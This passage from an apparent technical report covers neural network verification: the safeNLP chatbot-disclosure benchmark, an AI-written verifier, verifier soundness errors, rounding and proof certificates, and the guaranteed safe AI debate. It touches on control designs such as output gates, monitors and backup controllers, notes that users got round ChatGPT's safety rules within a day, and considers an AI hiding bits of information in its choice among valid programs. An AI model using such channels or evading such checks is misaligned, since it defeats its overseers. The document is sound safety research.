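AI systems could take over some of this work without anyone having to trust them. Wu and colleagues' program returns a valid bound whatever explanation it receives, so a wrong explanation can only weaken the bound. An AI system could propose thousands of explanations and keep the one that gives the strongest bound. Someone would still have to prove the theorem behind the program, or check an AI's proof of it.

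Uddin and colleagues used language models for less of the work, to help with coding, editing and searching the literature. They report that they produced and verified the formal statements and proofs themselves. An automatic search tried combinations of attention heads and neurons and found the circuit to switch off in their simplified transformer, but that network has only two heads.

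## A chatbot that must say it is a machine: the work of writing a specification

The networks in the previous section had exactly defined tasks, such as picking the largest of four numbers. Legal and medical duties are rarely defined so exactly. The VNN-COMP benchmark safeNLP starts from a legal duty. According to Ladner and colleagues, EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. Turning this duty into a specification that a verifier accepts took several steps, and each involved a choice that narrowed what the proof covers.

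### From a legal duty to a box

The network to be verified in the benchmark is a small filter, not a chatbot. It decides whether a message asks about the chatbot's identity. Some larger system would then have to answer truthfully, and the proof does not cover that answer.

The proposers needed examples to define which messages ask about identity. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), whose paper *NLP Verification* describes the method behind the benchmark, used R-U-A-Robot, a dataset that David Gros and colleagues had built from templates, crowd workers' contributions and existing data. It has 2,720 English messages that call for disclosure, 3,400 that do not, and 680 unclear ones. As a precaution, Casadio and colleagues counted the unclear messages as calling for disclosure, which brought that group to 3,400. The specification does not cover other languages or ways of asking that nobody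 thought of.

People can ask the same question in countless ways, so Casadio and colleagues used programs to generate rewordings. Some of these programs follow fixed rules, and others are language models:

| Method | Original | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter | Are you a robot? | Are you a ronot? |
| Delete a word | Can u tell me if you are a chatbot? | Can u tell if you are a chatbot? |
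| Change the tense | Can u tell me if you are a chatbot? | Can u tell me if you were a chatbot? |
| Ask a language model | How long will I be contagious? | How many years will I be contagious? |

The programs do not always preserve the meaning. The language model Vicuna reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question about identity. Unless someone removes such a sentence, the specification requires the filter to make a mistake.

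The filter takes numbers as input, so another language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, which has 30 entries in the benchmark. The verifier never analyzes Sentence-BERT. *ANTONIO* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, notes that ideally one would verify the language model and the filter together. Because only the filter is verified, the proof does not cover an unusual wording if Sentence-BERT places it far from the others.

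The next step is to draw the smallest box around each question and its rewordings, by taking the lowest and highest value of every entry. Suppose the vectors had only two entries and three wordings were at (0.1, 0.5), (0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.2). The box would run from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first entry and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second. It would also contain the corner (0.3, 0.5), which is not one of the wordings. With 30 entries, a box has 2^30 corners, or about a billion. Casadio and colleagues rotate the coordinates first so that the boxes fit more tightly. A convex hull, the tightest shape without dents, would fit better, but they judged that finding it in so many dimensions would take too much computation.

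The filter has 128 ReLUs, two outputs and about 4,200 parameters. Each specification defines a box by giving a range for each of the 30 inputs, and requires the filter to classify every point in the box as a question about identity. The proposers built a second filter in the same way to recognize medical questions. They then drew 1,080 boxes at random from the two sets and gave each a limit of 20 seconds, for a total of six hours, the maximum the competition allows.

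### 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 1,080 instances in 2026, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. Computing time was therefore not an obstacle for the best tools. It is harder to say what either number means for a chatbot.

A counterexample here is a list of 30 numbers that the filter misclassifies. When the inputs are pictures, a developer can look at the counterexample, because any array of allowed brightness values is a picture. Sentence-BERT turns sentences into vectors but can't turn vectors back into sentences, and many vectors don't correspond to any sentence. So the 662 counterexamples do not show that users could ask 662 questions that the filters would miss.

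A proof covers every sentence whose vector lies in the box, but nobody can list those sentences. The box is built to contain the original question and its known rewordings, which a developer could check by running the filter on them. The proof adds something to that check only if new sentences also fall in the box.

To measure how often this happens, Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 rewordings of the disclosure questions and counted how many fell inside each kind of box. The last column gives the share of boxes proved for whichever network did best.

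| Input sets for disclosure questions | New rewordings inside | Verifier | Sets proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry within 0.005 of a question | 1.95% | ERAN | 98.22% |
| Every entry within 0.05 of a question | 38.47% | Marabou | 18.46% |
| Boxes around word-level rewordings | 47.67% | Marabou | 45.12% |
| One large box around all questions | 50.91% | ERAN | 0% |

The tiny sets in the first row are easy to prove but almost useless. Drawing boxes around rewordings works much better than choosing a radius, because it covers more sentences and still allows more proofs. But the 47.67% includes rewordings in boxes that the verifier could not prove, so the share covered by a proof is smaller. The test is also generous, because the new rewordings have the same kinds of typos and word changes as those that define the boxes, while real users may phrase things quite differently.

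The medical filter was easier to verify. α,β-CROWN verified 88.41% of the boxes around rewordings that a language model had written, though these boxes contained only 28.74% of the new rewordings.

Casadio and colleagues also point out that the law would in theory require the filter to recognize every question about whether the chatbot is a machine, but their robustly trained filters were right on only about 92% of test messages. In addition, all 1,080 specifications require the answer "yes", so a filter that always outputs "yes" would satisfy every one of them. A chatbot with that filter would announce that it is a machine after every message, which might be annoying but would fulfill the legal duty. A medical filter of this kind would treat a question about football as a medical query.

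### Rebuilding the network to fit the format

In other benchmarks, the property was clear but the specification format could not express it, so people changed the network instead.

In one benchmark, a network predicts how to run an electricity grid's generators for a given demand. The property to verify is that its plan nearly satisfies four kinds of constraint: power balance at every node, and limits on lines, generators, and voltage. The formulas for these constraints contain sines and cosines, which the competition's original format does not support. The proposers therefore built the formulas into the network as a second part that computes how badly the plan violates each constraint, so the specification only has to require that this output is small. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 instances, but its proofs depend on the added formulas being correct. The proposers also acknowledge that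 the changes in demand they allow do not exactly match physical laws.

In another benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its output must stay close to a linear function of its inputs, which include the aircraft's distance from the center line. The format could not express this requirement, so the proposers added connections that carry the inputs unchanged to the output layer. Nine tools then solved all 60 instances.

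Sometimes people replace part of the system with a newly trained network. A "learned index" helps a database find records with a tree of networks, in which the first network selects which one to run next. Verifiers could not easily handle that selection step, so the proposers trained a single larger network to do the same job. For a drone controller, the same team trained a small network to imitate the drone's motion and verified the two networks together. In both cases the proofs apply to a system containing the substitute, and someone has to argue separately that the substitute matches what it replaced.

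### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

The new specification format removes some of this work. Roy, Daggitt and colleagues explain that version 1.0 assumed one network with a single input and a single output, so people had to merge networks before verifying them. As a result, they verified a different file from the one they deployed. A version 2.0 specification can refer to several networks, to several inputs and outputs of each, and to values inside hidden layers.

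The format also allows inputs and outputs in the same formula. The taxiing property could be written as a line such as "output ≤ a · position + b · heading + margin", with no extra connections. The grid formulas still cannot be expressed, because the format has addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons but no sine or cosine. They could go into a second network linked to the first by equations, leaving the network under test unchanged.

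Version 2.0 also requires authors to declare what kind of numbers they mean. They can name the finite-precision type that the network uses, or they can write "real", which lets the verifier ignore rounding. An author who writes "real" accepts that the result may be wrong for the deployed network. Roy, Daggitt and colleagues define the meaning of every specification mathematically and have formalized the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks proofs. However, ONNX, the usual file format for the networks, has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX, but it had not announced a release date by 2026.

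Adoption has been quick. Every benchmark in the 2026 main track came with a version 2.0 specification, and the tools could handle most of them. Version 2.0 changes little for safeNLP, however. The format now defines precisely what a box of 30 ranges means, but it cannot refer to the sentences the box is supposed to represent.

### What a script can write, and what it cannot

Specifying local robustness takes almost no human work per instance. Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark for networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. A script generates most of its properties by picking random test points and letting between two and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40%. Changing the random seed produces a new set. The benchmark also has a few "if-then" properties, which require the estimate to lie in an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges, and an engineer has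 to choose that expected range.

"Gives no harmful advice" is much harder to specify, and it has no accepted formal statement. Casadio and colleagues mention the question "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" The right answer depends on the painkiller, the dose and the person. A specification would have to define, for every possible question and answer, whether the answer could hurt the person who asked.

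The medical half of safeNLP avoids this problem by proving that a filter recognizes a medical question, so that a chatbot could decline to answer it. The questions come from sources such as Reddit, and experts and crowd workers had graded them by risk. Few questions had the higher grades, so Casadio and colleagues merged all the grades into one class, and the property therefore does not distinguish between levels of risk. Declining medical questions may well be a sensible safeguard, but it restricts the topic and does not guarantee anything about the advice.

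Developers can also use another network to define harm, as Wadhwa and colleagues did with Detoxify, but that network's mistakes then become part of the specification.

### Specifications drafted by AI

From experience, Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, rejects the old argument that specifications are easy to write because they need only simple mathematics. AI may help, since the models of late 2025 were far better than earlier ones at writing formal proofs, which an independent program can check.

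A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the specification, but no program exists that can confirm that the specification matches what people wanted. Suppose an AI agent must log in before it reads any data. An AI system might translate this requirement as "the agent logs in and reads data", which leaves out the order. The translation is grammatical, and a verifier would approve a plan that reads the data first.

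Errors of this kind appear to be common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how people specify, verify and restrict what AI agents do. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary English into PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. More generally, the survey reports that translations usually follow the grammar of the formal language but often get the meaning wrong.

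This evidence is thin. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, and each claim rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains. The benchmark tests planning descriptions, not properties of neural networks, and newer models may do considerably better. Still, a success rate of one in three would mean a person has to check every translation, which takes some of the same expertise as writing it.

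In safeNLP, part of the specification already comes from Vicuna, whose rewordings help determine the boxes. Casadio and colleagues suggest checking such sentences by having people rate them, counting the words they share with the original, and measuring how similar their vectors are, though this last check relies on a language model that nobody has verified.

Running a verifier can expose a specification that demands too much. The verifier is likely to find a counterexample, and someone may notice that the behavior is acceptable, as happened with one of the ACAS Xu properties. But if a specification demands too little, the verifier returns a proof and nobody has a reason to look again. An AI system that omits a condition on the output from a specification therefore makes a more dangerous mistake than one that adds an unnecessary condition.

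### Reusing a specification on a new model

Retraining changes a network's weights, so every proof has to be redone. For ordinary software, this can take a lot of work. The operating system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and according to Donaldson, its developers needed about a person-year to verify it again after adding one feature. Neural network verifiers run automatically, so repeating the proofs mostly takes machine time, as long as the specification still applies.

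How much of it still applies depends on what has changed. For safeNLP:

| What changes | Questions and labels | Boxes | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter is retrained | keep | keep | repeat |
| A new language model makes the vectors | keep | recompute | repeat |
| The chatbot gets users in another language | collect new ones | compute new ones | repeat |

A new language model gives the same sentence a different vector, so the old boxes would be meaningless. Recomputing them is quick, but the new model may group sentences differently, so someone should measure again how many new rewordings the boxes contain.

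In the simpler cases, VNN-LIB 2.0 lets developers keep the same specification when they export the network again or rename its parts, because the specification describes only the network's expected inputs and outputs. But a property of a hidden layer refers to an internal value by its name in the network file, and a model with a different design may have no corresponding value.

The most reusable specifications describe quantities that exist independently of the network. The distance between two aircraft means the same thing after retraining. So does a rule that an answer must not contain any address from a given list, and developers can apply that rule to any model that writes text.

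## A verifier written by an AI coding agent: cheaper tools and the trust they need

An AI coding agent wrote Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in VNN-COMP 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. They also entered nnenum, an older verifier of Bak's. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the main track:

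| | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 2,344.0 | 2,278.6 | 489.3 |
| Properties proved | 1,982 | 1,947 | 683 |
| Properties refuted | 1,182 | 1,161 | 695 |
| Total settled, of 3,373 | 3,164 | 3,108 | 1,378 |

Part of nnenum's deficit comes from entering only about half as many benchmarks and running without a graphics processor.

Vibecheck took only two months to build, but it combines published methods, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and the tunable slopes of α,β-CROWN, whose source code is public. Bak is also one of the competition's organizers and helped propose three of its benchmarks. In its description of the tool, the team does not report how many hours Wehbe and Bak worked, or whether they or the model chose the methods. So the result shows what experts can do with a coding agent, and a beginner might do much worse.

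The competition also suits a coding agent, which can run thousands of instances and see right away which ones are slow or unsolved. This quick feedback makes it easy to tune a tool to familiar benchmarks. In the main track, Vibecheck proved 98% as many properties as α,β-CROWN. It fell further behind on two benchmarks introduced in 2026, with 22 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 27 on certified training and 34 to 46 on the "isomorphic" aircraft networks. Tuning may explain the larger gaps, but these instances may also be harder.

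### Cheaper programming, same search

Of the four costs of verification, Vibecheck mainly lowers the cost of building a tool. Donaldson thinks coding agents are very good at this kind of work, such as connecting a verifier to a different solver or making it handle the odd features of real code. He is less sure that AI will produce high-quality software that lasts.

There is little evidence so far that AI also finds better bounds or search rules. Wehbe and Bak call Vibecheck's branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors "maybe new", but Vibecheck did not prove more properties than α,β-CROWN on any of the 24 main-track benchmarks. Over half of the 65-point gap between them came from the traffic sign benchmark, where Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36. *Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning to choose splits, but that improves one decision within a search that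 people designed.

AI may well find better methods soon, but any search rule it invents is still an algorithm, so the NP-hardness theorem applies to it. A rule that cut the number of cases a thousandfold would allow about ten more splits along each branch with the same computation. A new bound could help much more for some family of networks, as linear bounds did for the network g, but unless P = NP, no fast method can work for every network. Donaldson likewise argues that in software verification, a language model cannot shrink the set of states a verifier has to cover.

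### Wrong answers in the competition

If nobody has read all of a verifier's code, users need some other reason to believe its answers. The competition's record of errors is one place to look. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together:

| Tool | Errors | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86) |
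| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shifts (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright, n2v | 0 | – |

A high error count does not necessarily mean that a verifier gave false proofs. Agate's 661 errors on safeNLP almost match the 662 false properties in that benchmark, which fits its developer's explanation that a bug spoiled the counterexamples the tool had found.

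A low count is not much reassurance either, as SobolBox shows. This tool samples a network's outputs, searches near the highest and lowest ones, and reports "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these answers unsound, but the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and penalized it only twice. Most of the 204 properties probably hold, but SobolBox did not prove any of them. The competition penalizes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so Vibecheck's clean record is encouraging but cannot show that it is sound.

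The vision transformer result is the clearest example of one that nobody can check this way. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT was much weaker on other image classifiers, such as those for CIFAR-100, where it proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127.

The benchmark leaves out images with known counterexamples, so almost nothing in it could expose a false proof. A program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200 out of 200. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

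ACT may still be right, since the remaining pictures survived an attack with 1,000 restarts and are quite likely to be robust. ACT also compares its bounds with sampled runs of the network to catch mistakes, but sampling can miss the inputs for which a bound is wrong. Up to 77 of the properties may have no proof except ACT's. The claim also affected other tools' scores. The best result on each benchmark counts as 100 points, so α,β-CROWN got only 61.5 for its 123 proofs.

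### Hidden counterexamples and known answers

Benchmark designers can make false proofs easier to catch by hiding known counterexamples. SoundnessBench does this in networks where the usual gradient-based attacks rarely find a violation. SuperSimple relies on such an attack and found no counterexamples among the 60 instances, while PyRAT found 7, Vibecheck 39 and α,β-CROWN 45. A verifier with a subtle error would have many chances on this benchmark to report a false property as proved. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it.

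Troxell and colleagues instead calculate the right answer in advance. For a small classifier, they use a mixed-integer program to find the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction. Local robustness holds at any radius below this size and fails at any radius above it, so they can make instances as close to the boundary as they like.

At 0.999 times the exact distance, several verifiers reported counterexamples, although none exist. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. They found a more serious fault above the exact distance, where a popular verifier reported false properties as proved because of a bug in how it handled conditions joined by "or". Such conditions are very common, because a counterexample for a classifier of ten digits needs only one of the nine wrong digits to score highest, and a proof has to rule out all nine.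 The developers have since fixed the bug.

### Rounding errors

Because of rounding, even a verifier without bugs can prove something false about the network that actually runs. A network usually runs in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2^24, or 16,777,216, this format can represent only even numbers. Consider the network

h(x) = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

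Over the real numbers, h(x) equals x for every x between ½ and 1, so the property h(x) ≥ ½ has a valid proof. On a computer, x + 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216 for all these inputs, so the output is 0 and the property fails.

Trained networks rarely have such extreme weights, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. The errors matter when the network satisfies a property by an equally tiny margin.

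The order of additions can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs. The competition's organizers therefore fixed the exact software version on which they check counterexamples. They acknowledge that the verdict on a borderline input could still be different elsewhere.

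A verifier's own arithmetic also has rounding errors, which can make a bound slightly too tight. The usual remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To cover rounding errors in the running network as well, the verifier must widen the bounds by the largest error each of the network's operations can cause. PyRAT accounts for floating-point errors on ordinary processors, though its team ran it on a machine with a graphics processor in 2026. The verifier ny, an early release from alabsystems, attaches a certified bound on the rounding error to the arithmetic behind each verdict.

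### What a proof certificate contains

A proof certificate lets users check each answer without trusting the verifier, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

Take f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) again, with x between −1 and 1, and the property f(x) ≤ 1.5. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the two ReLUs. A counterexample would need y₁ + y₂ > 1.5. The certificate splits at x = 0 and derives a contradiction in each case:

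- If x ≥ 0, then y₁ = x and y₂ = 0, so a counterexample needs x > 1.5. But x ≤ 1, which would make 1 greater than 1.5.
- If x ≤ 0, then y₁ = 0 and y₂ = −x, so a counterexample needs −x > 1.5. But −x ≤ 1, which leads to the same contradiction.

In general, the certificate is a tree of splits. Each case at the end of a branch comes with a list of multipliers, one for each linear constraint. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results must give a contradiction. The verifier has to search for the splits and multipliers, while the checker only has to confirm that each split covers both states of its ReLU and that each sum is a contradiction. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that the checker can do this without division, which helps keep the arithmetic stable. If a check fails, the user gets a warning, but the property may still hold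 because the flaw may be only in the certificate.

The checker must be correct too, but it is a much smaller program than the verifier. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes one written in Imandra, a language with a built-in prover. This checker uses exact numbers instead of floating-point ones, which makes it slower than an earlier checker in C++. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues add a proof that the checker is sound.

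The main obstacle is the size of the certificates, which can take up a lot of memory even for small networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods that shorten certificates by deleting facts that the verifier derived during its search but were not needed for the proof. The best method made certificates 37 to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88%, but increased verification time by 7 to 20%.

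These savings are useful, but they do not change how certificates grow. If every split doubles the number of cases, an 82% reduction offsets fewer than three levels of splits. For the network g with 60 terms, it would shorten an interval-based certificate from about 1.1 billion cases to about 200 million.

A certificate also leaves two of the earlier problems unsolved. It proves that the network meets the specification as written, which may not be what people wanted. If it treats the network's numbers as exact, it does not cover the rounding that occurs when the network runs.

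### AI-written proofs about software

Formal proof of ordinary software has changed much faster. It used to require enormous human work. According to Donaldson, the proofs for the seL4 kernel run to about 165,000 lines, 19 times the length of its code. With late-2025 AI models, he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs that he had never used. Proof assistants reject invalid proofs, so a model's mistakes can waste time but cannot produce a false theorem. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects that people will eventually stop reading AI-written code that comes with a proof, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

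One large experiment supports part of this. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Vaughan (2026) describes how Tobias Philipp supervised a coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including the encryption protocol TLS 1.3. Philipp wrote none of the code. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, and supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand. The proofs still missed several critical defects.

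Some of this progress carries over to neural networks. A verifier is ordinary software with a clear specification that if it returns "proved", no counterexample exists. AI could help to write a verifier and a proof of its soundness, which would cover every later result. For a fast tool such as Vibecheck, the proof would also have to deal with rounding and with the code that runs on graphics processors, while a certificate checker would be easier to prove sound.

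The software that runs a language model is another candidate. Donaldson and colleagues in London and Lausanne have started a project called Keystone to build such software with machine-checked proofs. The software has an unusually clean specification, because the model's weights and the preceding tokens determine what it should compute. The proof would show that the software runs the model faithfully, but not whether the model's answers are safe.

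AI can also help with proofs about a network's surroundings. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) divide the verification of a system that contains a network into three parts. For an aircraft on a taxiway, these would be:

1. Environment: any controller that steers back toward the center line strongly enough keeps the aircraft on the taxiway.
2. Embedding: the numbers that enter and leave the network correctly represent positions and steering commands.
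3. Network: this particular network steers back strongly enough.

People can write the first proof in a proof assistant, so AI can probably help with it. *Vehicle*, a tool by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, aims to connect the other two. But according to the slides, proving the third part in a proof assistant is infeasible, because networks are massive and their individual parts have no meaning of their own.

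The main difference between software and a trained network is that a programmer writes each function for a purpose, while nobody chose a purpose for the network's individual weights. A proof about software can establish what one function does and then use that result elsewhere. Donaldson suspects that AI is good at writing proofs because the task is more like programming than like solving an NP-hard problem. That skill would help with a network whose workings someone can explain, such as the paired ReLUs of Troxell and colleagues. Most trained networks have no such explanation, so a verifier has to search.

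Donaldson sees growing evidence that AI can repair a program's old proof after the program changes, but a retrained network needs new proofs.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes avoiding the problem by not deploying the most powerful networks. Instead, these networks would convert what they have learned into ordinary software with proofs. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger share of their knowledge this way.

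## Guaranteed safe AI: the proposal to rest safety on proof, and its critics

Tegmark's plan is one version of a broader proposal called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently capable AI systems should have to provide quantitative evidence that the systems are safe, much as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Tegmark and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, are co-authors. The paper expresses doubt that testing can ever provide such evidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety rules within a day.

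### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system needs three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

The specifications in earlier sections only restrict a network's outputs, whereas a world model lets a specification restrict the effects of those outputs. For example, Property 3 of ACAS Xu forbids the advice "clear of conflict" in certain situations. With a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond to advice, a specification could instead require that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other.

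The guarantee does not have to be a full proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Test results, from improvised tests to randomized templates |
| 4–5 | An automated search for failures |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what it has not yet covered |
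| 9 | An upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider levels 8 to 10 strong enough. A proof that failure is impossible counts as level 9, with a bound of 0. BEAVER's bounds for a single prompt are also level 9, so a high level doesn't mean that the specification covers much. World models and specifications have their own scales. The specification scale runs from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want.

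### Checking the action instead of the network

Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers build the AI and allow the verifier to check only its outputs, so the proposal does not require a proof about the weights of a large network.

Suppose a large network controls the pump of a water tank that holds 100 units. Every minute it requests an amount u between 0 and 10 units. After someone switches the pump off, up to 10 more units can still arrive. The specification is that the tank never overflows. A small program, the gate, reads the water level h and applies one rule:

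accept the request if h + u ≤ 90, and otherwise switch the pump off

After an accepted request, the level is at most 90, because water use can only lower it. If the gate then switches the pump off, at most 10 more units arrive, so the level stays at or below 100. This proof is the same whether the network has a thousand weights or a trillion.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a more general design of this kind, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller may take any action as long as a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety. The verifier only has to look a few steps ahead to check that this condition holds.

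The tank's guarantee is narrow, though. A network that never pumps water also satisfies the specification, but it would leave the town without water. The proof assumes, too, that water enters only through the pump.

### Dickson: the proof is about a model

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* attacks assumptions of this second kind. Dickson argues that guarantees can only apply to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. For example, the tank could still overflow if a storm filled it through an open roof, even though the proof was valid. Dickson's own example is the Perseverance mission to Mars, where the guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing.

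The reply is that a world model must be sound but need not be exact. If the gauge may be wrong by up to 3 units, the model can include that error, and the gate accepts a request only if the reading plus u is at most 87. This also answers Dickson's objection that a proof would need detailed data about the starting conditions, since a range is enough. Rain is harder to handle because, if it can add a unit per minute, switching off the pump no longer protects the tank, and someone has to install an overflow pipe.

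Such a model is a relaxation of the world, and it has the same drawback as a relaxation of a network. The wider its ranges, the more safe actions the gate refuses. The response also includes a monitor that would compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to the backup if they disagree. This works if the disagreement is detectable before any damage occurs.

Some doubt about the model will remain, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest carrying it into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps is safe with a probability of at least

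(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.0001 and one step per minute, this is 99.4% over an hour, 86.6% over a day and 36.5% over a week. Dickson expects useful guarantees to cover only short periods. The response accepts that this may be true and proposes verifying the system again for each new period. But a new proof from the same model does not make the model more accurate, so the risk keeps adding up unless new observations improve the model.

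Dickson also accuses supporters of promising failure rates of 0%. The response is stronger on this point, because the 2024 definition explicitly allows bounds on probability. Dickson asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. The suggested answer is cryptographic authentication, which requires hardware that nobody has tampered with.

### Hatfield-Dodds: the difficulty has moved

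Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing software against general properties. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) nevertheless gives three reasons why formal verification will not make AI safe.

One objection is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal tools, and that proofs which treat its floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant. The claim about size is consistent with the estimate that computing a single set of full bounds for a frontier-sized model would take one accelerator 7.6 years. The claim about real numbers goes too far, since rounding matters mainly when a property holds by a tiny margin. Neither claim affects the gate on the water tank.

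A better objection is that guaranteed safe AI leaves the problem unsolved, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. According to the published response, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can check them.

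Moving the problem helps if it moves to something engineers understand better, as in the tank example, where it moves from a network's weights to the behavior of a pump. DNA synthesis is a harder case. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed machines that prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, and Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The response suggests a more modest check of whether any of a virus's proteins could let it enter a human cell. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, and the response concedes that the wider defense system it describes is beyond current capabilities. Even then, the proof would not cover every danger, because a virus that cannot infect humans could still destroy a crop.

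### Letting the large model write something small

The third idea Hatfield-Dodds criticizes is that AI should write verified software, which Tegmark calls "vericoding" in *Provably Safe AI*. A person writes the specification, an AI system writes both the program and a proof, and a checker of about 300 lines of Python confirms the proof. After that, only the program runs.

The effort a proof takes now depends on the program and its specification, not on the size of the network that wrote them. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verifying the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code (Donaldson counts 8,700), or roughly one line per person per day. At the 20- to 40-fold saving that Vaughan reports for AI-written security software, seL4 would take one person 8 to 16 months, but the two projects proved different things.

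AI systems were already fairly good at writing verified programs in 2025. Tegmark reports that they produced them from specifications in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. According to Ammann, the benchmark had more than 12,000 specifications and the models had no special training for it. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This specification is one line long and covers every file, but a program that copies files without making them smaller would also satisfy it.

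The small artifact can also be a neural controller. Current verifiers prove properties of an ACAS Xu network in seconds, and would do so whether a person or a frontier model had designed it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann puts hope in "neural certificates" for physical systems, which are learned functions whose existence implies that a system behaves well. A classical example is a function that falls at every step until the system reaches its target. If a controller halves the system's distance x from the target every second, x² is such a function, because it falls to a quarter of its value every second. When the function is itself a network, checking it is another network verification problem, but a small one.

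A program could pass the check and still contain something unwanted that the specification does not cover. The response to the critics would require a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give the one right answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. But few programming tasks have a single solution. A specification that accepts 1,024 programs lets the AI encode 10 bits in its choice, and a realistic one accepts far more. The response therefore also considers limiting how much information the choice can carry.

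Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, so people will keep deploying networks for those. Tegmark conjectures in response that smarter networks can export more of their learned knowledge. So far this has little support beyond the success rates above, which measure how well AI writes programs on request, not how much of its own skill it can write down. Hatfield-Dodds also points out that anyone can turn an AI tool into an agent with a simple loop that prompts it for the next action and carries that action out. A gate can block dangerous requests from such an agent only if its owner installs one.

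### Power grids, but not chatbots

The response names electrical grids, supply chains, and research and development processes as good uses, because engineers understand them well and small errors in the model do not grow chaotically. Secure hardware and bug-free software also fit. The response rules out chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally, and expresses doubt about tasks that depend on what individual people do.

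Dalrymple and colleagues had already said that harmful advice from a chatbot is hard to specify. Requiring that the AI never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would help only if someone could reliably read its beliefs. But their examples included a household robot and an agent for medical diagnosis, so the later response seems to limit the proposal to a narrower range of uses.

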